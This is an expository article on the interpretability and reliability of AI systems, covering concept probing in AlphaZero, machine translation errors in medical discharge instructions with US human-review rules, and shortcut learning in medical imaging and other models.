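The figures do not show why the value network rates that final position higher. Its estimate comes from 17,689 input numbers, which pass through layers with about 4 million weights, roughly a fifteenth as many as in AlexNet. Even so, no weight or unit is labelled with a meaning such as "the black group on the left is in danger". A doctor would face a similar problem with a program that listed the diagnoses it had considered, with their probabilities, but could not identify the signs behind them.

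People have still learned a great deal from these programs. Silver describes how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, discovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then abandoned some of them for its own alternatives, which professionals now study. Dharna and colleagues also cite research from 2023 that found human play had improved. Players can safely learn by copying a sequence, trying it against opponents and working out their own reasons for its success, because they only lose a game if it fails.

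### Looking for chess ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. Researchers who wanted to know what its network had learned mostly studied chess, which has many named ideas. Ordinary chess programs already contain formulas for many of them, such as king safety or the number of squares a player's pieces can reach.

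*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested for human chess concepts with probes. A probe is a weighted sum of the outputs of one layer's units, fitted to predict how strongly a concept is present in a position. If it succeeds on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept. Probes succeeded for many human concepts and often predicted them better from the inner layers than from the raw board, so the network must have been computing something relevant to them. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which side had more pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it cannot have copied these ideas from people.

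However, a successful probe shows only that information is present in the network, and AlphaZero might not use that information to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues say their method measures correlation, not causation. The probes also tended to reconstruct human concepts incompletely.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether concepts influence AlphaZero's choice of move. For each of several concepts that people had already labelled, they shifted the outputs of one layer of the network in the direction that represented the concept. The network then got better at puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it concerns broad themes, not the reasons for a particular move.

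The researchers mainly wanted to find ideas that people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for directions in the network's internal outputs that separated the two. To check that a direction stood for something useful, they tried to teach it to a weaker version of the network using example positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because they did not seem new compared with human games.

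Four grandmasters tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's play in those puzzles, and then solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

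The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The numbers are small, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, so some of the gain may come from practice or easier puzzles. On one concept, giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in the later test.

Schut and colleagues had found the concepts as directions in a list of thousands of numbers, and the grandmasters worked out a meaning from examples without being told what any concept was. One concept seemed to combine improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The grandmaster had missed the point of the detour but could explain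 it after seeing the continuation. People can therefore put some of AlphaZero's ideas into words, but doing so took expert players and careful selection of both concepts and puzzles.

A later attempt to automate more of this work was less successful. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extracted features from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Some features appeared to represent ideas such as a threat from a rook, but Poupart chose the examples by hand. When a classifier used the features to pick out positions from the better lines of play, only 58% of the positions it picked were correct.

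### Can a language model give the reasons?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce a fluent reason for any chess move. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) devised a way to test such reasons. They took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish, the strongest chess program, to continue play after the best move and after a weaker one. They then gave a language model four positions that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker one, and asked it to propose motifs, features present in the good positions and absent from the bad ones. The model had to write each motif as a short piece of code that returns true or false.

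The researchers tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight came from good play after the best move and eight from play after the weaker one. The other eight began with the best move but later lost the advantage through a mistake, so they looked very similar to the good positions. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

When eight language models proposed motifs directly, their average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the lowest. One of its motifs checked only whether each queen was on a particular square. This matched the examples, but it also matched all eight positions in which the advantage was gone, so it scored zero.

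Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first uses a language model to build a collection of general motifs. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program counts how often it is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions and do not overlap too much with others. To explain a move, it selects the motifs that best fit the positions the move leads to. BinProp raised every model's chess score, to between 17.4% and 29.6%. The best score in Go was 31.4%.

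These scores are useful for comparing explanations with each other, but they do not mean that about 30% of the explanations were right. Only the worst of the three groups counts, so code that flipped a coin for each position would average about 35%. Scores can fall below that because a motif that is true of every position in a bad group gets zero. Fifteen titled chess players who compared explanations from the two methods preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, although the margin of error includes an even split.

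Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation was faithful. The test measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, and the researchers state that it does not measure whether the idea matches the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp does not examine the engine's internals. "White is ahead in material" may be a good reason to prefer a position even if the engine evaluated it in a different way. An older method, which does use probes inside Leela Chess Zero to choose the concepts for its commentary, scored only 5.1% with the same language model that gave BinProp its best result. A sound general idea may be more useful to a chess student than a faithful explanation, but someone who needs to know whether a program will fail in the next position needs the faithful explanation, and a fluent one can hide that it is missing.

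### Weaknesses that winning did not reveal

AlphaGo's 494 wins against other programs had not exposed the weakness that appeared after Move 78. NPR noted at the time that AlphaGo's programmers did not play Go well enough to test its weaknesses themselves. Self-play does not solve this problem, because a program that trains against itself mainly practises positions its own style of play produces, and may have serious faults in positions it seldom reaches.

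Researchers have since found such faults, previously unnoticed, in very strong Go programs. Schut and colleagues mention evidence from 2022 that AlphaZero, too, may be vulnerable to adversarial changes in a position, much as AlexNet mistook a school bus for an ostrich when its pixels were altered. People found these weaknesses by trying to make the programs fail, not by reading the reasons for their moves.

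## How does neural machine translation work, and who can check its output?

Bad translations can be harder to detect than bad moves in Go, whose effects usually show on the board eventually. People mostly use translation programs when they cannot read one of the two languages, so they may never notice an error. Google's engineers lost much of their ability to trace where a bad translation came from in 2016, when the company began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network.

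### Phrase tables

A phrase-based system learns from a parallel corpus, which is a collection of sentences paired with human translations. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) outlines the standard design. A program works out which words correspond in each pair of sentences and collects the matching phrases in a phrase table. Every entry has four scores, based on how often the two phrases translate each other and how well their individual words match, in both directions. A language model scores how likely a candidate sentence is in the target language, and a reordering model scores changes in word order. The system looks for the candidate with the highest total of

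*λ*₁ log *h*₁ + *λ*₂ log *h*₂ + …,

where each *h* is a score and each *λ* sets how much that score counts. A tuning program chooses the *λ*s that give the best results on a separate set of translated sentences.

In the French phrase *avocat mûr*, *mûr* means ripe and *avocat* can mean either lawyer or avocado. Suppose the phrase table gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.8 and "avocado" 0.2, while the language model gives "ripe lawyer" a probability of one in 100,000 and "ripe avocado" one in 1,000. If both *λ*s are 1, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. "Ripe avocado" scores 0.0002 and "ripe lawyer" 0.000008, so the system chooses "ripe avocado", whose score is 25 times higher.

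An engineer can see from these figures that the language model's score was the deciding factor. If an entry in the phrase table is wrong, the engineer can delete it or look for the sentences it came from. The system must also account for every source word, and it records which source phrase produced each phrase of the translation.

These systems were very large. One built for *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) had 516 million phrase-table entries and combined more than 10,000 scores, one of which came from a neural network. It would fail Lipton's strict test of transparency, since nobody could step through all of it, but a person could trace a single bad phrase to its entry in the table.

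### Word pieces, encoder, decoder and attention

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that learns the whole task of translation from sentence pairs, without a phrase table. The system first splits the text into word pieces, fragments that occur often in the training text. For example, it splits "Jet makers feud" into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". With about 32,000 pieces, it can spell almost any word, including names that were not in the training text.

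The pieces go into the encoder, a stack of eight layers. The layers are recurrent, meaning they process the sentence one piece at a time and carry a list of numbers forward from each piece to the next. The bottom layer does this in both directions. The encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each piece, and these also depend on the surrounding words. Simple stacks of this kind had worked well with up to four layers and very poorly with more than eight. Google's team avoided this problem by adding each layer's input to its output, the same kind of shortcut that had made very deep residual networks trainable.

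The decoder, which also has eight layers, writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step it gives every piece in the vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and on the pieces it has already written. The probability of a whole translation *Y* of a source sentence *X* is the product of these:

*P*(*Y*|*X*) = *P*(*y*₁|*X*) · *P*(*y*₂|*y*₁, *X*) · *P*(*y*₃|*y*₁, *y*₂, *X*) · …

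Training adjusts the weights so that the human translations in the corpus become more probable. When the system translates, it extends several partial translations at once, because the most probable first word does not always lead to the best sentence.

An attention network connects the decoder to the encoder. Before each step, it gives every source piece *t* a score *s*ₜ, which depends on the decoder's current state and on *x*ₜ, the encoder's list of numbers for that piece. Softmax, the function that AlexNet used to produce probabilities, converts the scores into attention weights. The decoder then receives the weighted average of the lists:

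*p*ₜ = softmax(*s*)ₜ,  *a* = Σₜ *p*ₜ*x*ₜ.

Suppose three source pieces have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the lists for the three pieces start with 10, 20 and 30, the list the decoder receives starts with about 14.2. Anyone can read these weights, but the scores come from another small neural network, with 1,024 units in its hidden layer.

Neural systems sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated, and Google used the attention weights to discourage this. For each piece of the source sentence, the system adds up the attention it received over the whole translation. A total of 1 or more leaves the translation's score unchanged. A total of 0.1 adds 0.2 · log 0.1, or −0.46, to the score, making the system more likely to choose a different candidate. This reduces omissions, but the system still doesn't have to account for every source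 word, whereas a phrase-based system does.

### The 60% figure

Google reported that the new system made 60% fewer translation errors on average than the phrase-based one, but it based this figure on ratings rather than a count of errors. People fluent in both languages compared translations by the old system, the new system and a human side by side, rating each from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). They rated translations of 500 sentences for each of six translation directions, such as English to Spanish. The percentage is the share of the ratings gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed.

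From Chinese to English, for example, the average rating rose from 3.69 to 4.26, while human translations scored 4.64. The new system therefore closed 60% of the gap between the old system and human translations, but only about a quarter of the gap between the old system and a perfect score of 6. It did best from English to Spanish, where it closed 87% of the gap with human translations.

The sentences came from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu, Schuster and colleagues describe them as isolated and relatively simple. The researchers left longer texts and especially difficult cases for later work. They also disagreed with some of the ratings, including full marks for a French sentence that had grammatical mistakes and a changed meaning.

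Automatic scoring could not replace the bilingual raters. The usual measure, BLEU, compares a machine translation with a human one by counting the short word sequences they share. When Google's team trained their English-to-French system further to score well on a similar measure, its BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

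In Google's tests, one English sentence described recent events that had "unnerved foreign investors and locals". The neural system translated "unnerved" as *attiré* ("attracted"), which is good French but means nearly the opposite of the original. In another sentence, it mistranslated a dog walker as a dog sled. The older system chose the right sense for both words.

The decoder learns to write a likely next word, given the source and the words before it. Business news often describes events that attract foreign investors, which probably explains the first mistake. A French reader who hadn't seen the English would have no reason to doubt the sentence.

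Readers could more often tell when a phrase-based system had made a mistake. One translated "The United States is not conducting electronic surveillance" with the words *Les Etats-Unis n'est pas effectuer*, roughly "the United States is not to carry out", which any French speaker can see is wrong. But older systems also made mistakes that were hard to notice. In 2015, *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese* examined Google's translations of 60 American health documents. Wrong word senses made up 40% of the errors and wrong word order 22%. A reader will probably notice jumbled word order but may miss a wrong sense that fits the sentence.

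In extreme cases, a neural system writes a sentence unrelated to the source, which researchers call a hallucination. Koehn and Knowles provoked such failures in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) by training systems on one kind of text and testing them on another. A neural system trained on translations of the Koran turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls". A phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced the obviously useless "Schaue by dich around".

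*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Firat and colleagues, 2018) showed that adding one word to the source could make a system hallucinate on a sentence it had previously translated properly. Companies can screen out some of these failures. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared ways of detecting hallucinations, using more than 3,000 German-to-English translations that people had labelled. The best method that needed no human translation for comparison was to check the probability the system had assigned to its own output. A low probability is a useful warning that a translation has little to do with its source, but it is less likely to expose a single wrong word that fits the context well.

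### Do attention weights explain a translation?

Attention weights seemed to restore some of what engineers had lost with the phrase table, because they link each output word to words in the source. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who introduced attention to neural translation in 2014, showed the weights as heatmaps. In one, as the network outputs *zone économique européenne*, the attention moves backwards through "European Economic Area", matching the words as a bilingual person would.

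Attention weights do not always match word pairings so neatly. Koehn and Knowles compared the weights with pairings from a conventional alignment program. The two mostly agreed, but in a German-to-English system the attention usually fell one word away from where it should have been. Wu, Schuster and colleagues also warn that alignments based on attention are unstable in deep networks. This is not surprising, because the encoder's numbers for one word already contain information about its neighbours, so the decoder can get information about a word without giving that word much weight.

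Jain and Wallace (2019) raised a broader objection in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained networks with attention on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions, then changed only the attention weights. They could often find very different weights that gave almost the same output. If a network would classify a film review as negative whether its attention was on "dreadful" or on "the", the weight on "dreadful" cannot be the reason for that classification.

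Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for each input. A real network has much less freedom, because it has to learn one way of assigning weights that works for all inputs. On some of the datasets, a network that gave every word equal weight did about as well as one with learned attention, so those tasks were of little use for studying attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a decision may have more than one valid explanation.

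Neither of these papers tested translation, where the network depends more heavily on attention. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues did so in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019). Altering the attention weights seriously damaged translations, although it had made little difference when a network classified a single text. The weights therefore affect what a translation system writes, but they don't show how the decoder uses the information it receives. The decoder could write "attracted" even if all the attention fell on "unnerved".

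Attention weights may be more useful for detecting hallucinations than for explaining translations, since Lee and colleagues found that attention followed unusual patterns during hallucinations. The weights have also become harder to interpret, because most new translation systems since 2017 have used the transformer, a type of network that applies attention many times in every layer and so has no single table of weights to read. Researchers who study how newer models translate also look for internal features that several languages share.

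### Discharge instructions

Patients leaving an emergency department get written instructions about what drugs to take and when to come back. Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but many have no quick way to get a written translation, so staff turn to Google Translate. Often the doctor cannot read the translation and the patient cannot read the English, so neither can compare the two.

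*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested translations of 20 common instructions into seven languages. Twenty native speakers who did not work in health care explained in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of cases overall, but the rate varied widely between languages.

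| Language | Volunteers | Meaning kept | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% | 87–98% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% | 80–96% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% | 67–93% |
| Chinese | 3 | 82% | 70–91% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% | 62–89% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% | 51–81% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% | 38–71% |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the volunteers for each language all judged the same 20 translations. All of them also knew English well, which may have helped them guess what a garbled sentence was supposed to mean.

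An Armenian translation changed advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an "anti-tank missile", which a patient would know to ask about. A more dangerous Chinese translation changed an instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, into one to stop taking soybean because the patient's "soybean level" was too high. A patient could follow that instruction and keep taking Coumadin.

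Many translation errors are harmless. Taira and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues in which professional translators found errors in 8% of Spanish translations and 19% of Chinese ones, while 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese translations were judged potentially harmful. Khoong and colleagues concluded that a machine translation could accompany the English instructions if it carried a warning. Taira and colleagues thought that staff should not rely on Google Translate for patient instructions at all. They recommend giving patients the English text, having an interpreter go through it by phone, and then asking patients to repeat the instructions in their own words, so that a doctor can catch a misunderstanding without reading the patient's language.

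Language models may be safer, though the evidence is thin. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, using the versions available in September 2024. Each tool translated four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

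Google Translate and Copilot each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. The problems were in abbreviations and in explanations of the diagnosis. ChatGPT-4 produced none, but it translated only 12 texts. A tool that made a harmful error in one in five texts would still have about a 7% chance of translating 12 texts without one.

Language models' results also vary by language. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study of children's discharge instructions in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Portuguese. In another study, ChatGPT made an unacceptable number of errors translating information about children's surgery into Vietnamese. Newer models may do better, but hospitals would need to test them in each language they use.

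A ban on machine translation would not give every patient a professional translation. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Many of the others may have to choose between an unreliable translation and instructions they cannot read.

### The American rule on human review

Federal regulations in the United States deal with this problem by requiring a person who can read both texts. The rule appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, and applies to hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these circumstances:

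- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge instructions seem to meet at least one of the conditions that require human review. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a guide for health-care companies, Nguyen (2026) writes that many health-care documents are likely to meet at least one, so using AI translation without human review might break the rule. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considered requiring review of every machine translation but decided against it.

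According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department justified the rule by saying that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates too high for use in health settings. That is hard to reconcile with the favourable conclusion Khoong and colleagues reached about Spanish and Chinese. The large differences between languages, and a doctor's inability to tell which translations are bad, are stronger reasons for review.

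The rule allows some flexibility in emergencies. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) gives the example of a paramedic who has no other way to talk to a patient. The paramedic may use machine translation, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Where the rule does not require a review, the letter advises health-care providers to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

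The review requirement is still in force, despite two changes to the surrounding law. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the gender identity provisions of the 2024 regulations that contain the requirement. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on national origin, which cover people with limited English. In July 2026, HHS removed rules under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 against practices that have a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that this change affects only that Act. The review requirement is in separate regulations under the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

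Some states have added their own rules. California requires a disclaimer on AI-generated communications that no human has reviewed, according to Nguyen. The disclaimer warns patients of possible mistakes but does not help them find any. In May 2026, the state senate was considering a bill under which AI output without human review would not count as a translation.

Human review takes time and does not guarantee a good translation. In the 2015 study of health documents, Chinese speakers with a background in health corrected Google's drafts at about 41 characters a minute. At that speed, a hundred-word discharge note would take roughly four minutes. Raters who did not know which versions had begun as machine drafts still consistently preferred the ones that people had translated from scratch.

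## Can a model be accurate for the wrong reasons?

A model's prediction about a patient may be right for a reason that will not hold for the next patient, which makes it harder to check than a translation. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but has nothing to do with the real task. Researchers also speak of Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how Hans had learned to respond to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace many of deep learning's failures to shortcuts.

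### Two hospitals and a misleading score

The test set usually comes from the same pool as the training examples, so a shortcut that works across the whole pool also raises the model's test accuracy. A bigger test set from that pool only measures the inflated accuracy more precisely.

Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 chest X-rays, and 30% of the patients at hospital A have the disease, compared with 2% at hospital B. A model learns only to recognise the hospital, perhaps from the lettering on the image, and gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low one.

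The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one patient with the disease and one without it at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the sick patient the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ · P(*s*₊ = *s*₋),

where *s*₊ is the sick patient's score and *s*₋ the healthy patient's. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

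The pool contains 320 sick and 1,680 healthy patients, which makes 537,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In 294,000 of them, the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 14,000, the sick patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, and the model ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 229,600, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or about 0.76, for a model that cannot detect the disease at all. Within either hospital, every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5.

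Scoring each hospital separately would reveal this model's flaw. So would external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or times not included in its training data.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something close to this in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, which came from radiologists' reports, recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, then tested it on new patients.

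| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network did about as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as it did within either of the hospitals that supplied its training images. The pooled score of 0.931 was therefore misleadingly high, and the drop to 0.815 is not good evidence that the network failed in a new place. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUC could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital did lose accuracy elsewhere in some comparisons. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, although the two institutions also labelled pneumonia differently.

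The team then tested whether the difference in disease rates was the cause. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two while keeping the overall rate at 5%. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a preprint of the study, reports that when both institutions had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same two places and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so an engineer who tested only on patients from the original two institutions would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

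Heatmaps, which colour an image by how much each part contributed to the output, showed that one clue to the hospital's identity was the metal token radiology staff place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. These tokens differ between hospitals. But a network trained to name the hospital could do so without the token. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Masking the tokens in response to the heatmap would therefore have left most of the shortcut in place.

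Restricting a model to one hospital may not solve the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers later looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one manufacturer's images were stored with black and white reversed.

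Networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays showed the same pattern. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that the networks were highly accurate on images from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on images from other sources.

### A van that followed the grass

*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes ALVINN, a small network that steered a van using camera images after about four minutes of training on a person's driving. Pomerleau trained one version on two miles of divided highway with grass along the left side. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the top corner of the image, and the triangle was larger when the van was further left. Its size was therefore a good guide to steering, and the network came to depend on it more than on the lane markings.

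This network drove for about four miles before reaching a bridge where concrete barriers replaced the grass. There it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. On 32 test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, its steering error was more than double its average for the whole test set.

The fault appeared at the bridge, and Pomerleau found its cause in the network's weights. ALVINN had only four units between its input and its output, so he could draw each unit's weights as a picture, as Krizhevsky and colleagues later did with AlexNet's first layer. The largest weights were in the top corners. He first added random speckle to the training images, but this made the steering worse because it hid the lane markings and left the grass visible. He then altered three-quarters of the images at each pass, changing the colour of objects or inserting false ones, mostly near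 the top corners. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles.

Pomerleau doubted that more training drives would have been enough. Bridges are so rare that a network can lower its average error by relying on the grass, even if it makes large errors on the few images without it. For the same reason, collecting data from more patients may not remove a shortcut from a hospital's model.

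### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

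Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs. They set the networks aside because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

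Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that was more flexible but still readable. It used 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients and had the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where *p* is the probability of death and *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that anyone can look at as a graph. The last sum covers ten pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The contributions simply add up. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, for instance, which raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 23% if nothing else changes.

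This model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Its graphs again showed a lower risk for asthma. They also showed a lower risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may get treatment earlier. A conference abstract on the project, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and explains that the team missed these patterns because the rule-based program happened to produce no rules about them. The decision to distrust the neural networks therefore looks sound, although nobody appears to have confirmed that the networks had learned any of these patterns.

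A doctor can repair the readable model by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve. This may not remove the pattern completely, because other facts about the patient, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information.

External validation would probably not have exposed the asthma problem. Other hospitals also treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively, so the model would have predicted deaths accurately there too. Its predictions go wrong only when someone uses them to change who receives care. Zech and colleagues mention a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays labelled with the condition show a chest drain, which is used to treat it, so a network may learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing at another hospital might not expose this either, because doctors use drains there too. A test set of collapsed lungs without drains would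 reveal the fault, but someone would have to suspect the fault to build one.

### The horse and the source tag

A heatmap can raise the suspicion that a model is accurate for the wrong reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two programs that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The team included Samek and Müller, who had helped make the 2017 argument for explanations. Both programs did very well on the test set. For some pictures of horses, however, one program's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed.

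The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the program's confidence in the label "horse", and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the program's answer from "car" to "horse".

The program that relied on the tag was an older type of image classifier, although people often tell this story about neural networks. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. But the network had a different shortcut, which was to treat a plain blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the engineers filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filled area was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into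 groups, and they confirmed it by filling the borders differently.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Some cues are harder to classify as right or wrong. The pictures that Zeiler and Fergus made of AlexNet's filters often showed parts of objects, which supported the idea that networks recognise things by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People recognised a cat covered in elephant skin as a cat, but a ResNet classified it as an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9% and the ResNet 22.1%.

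ImageNet's own test could not have revealed this reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still reaches a top-5 accuracy of 70%. When they repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture uninformative, the ResNet's bias toward shape rose from 22% to 81%.

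*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. In the mixed images, the texture also filled the background, which gave it an advantage, and the people in the study answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images, and ConvNeXtV2, a more modern network, kept 65%.

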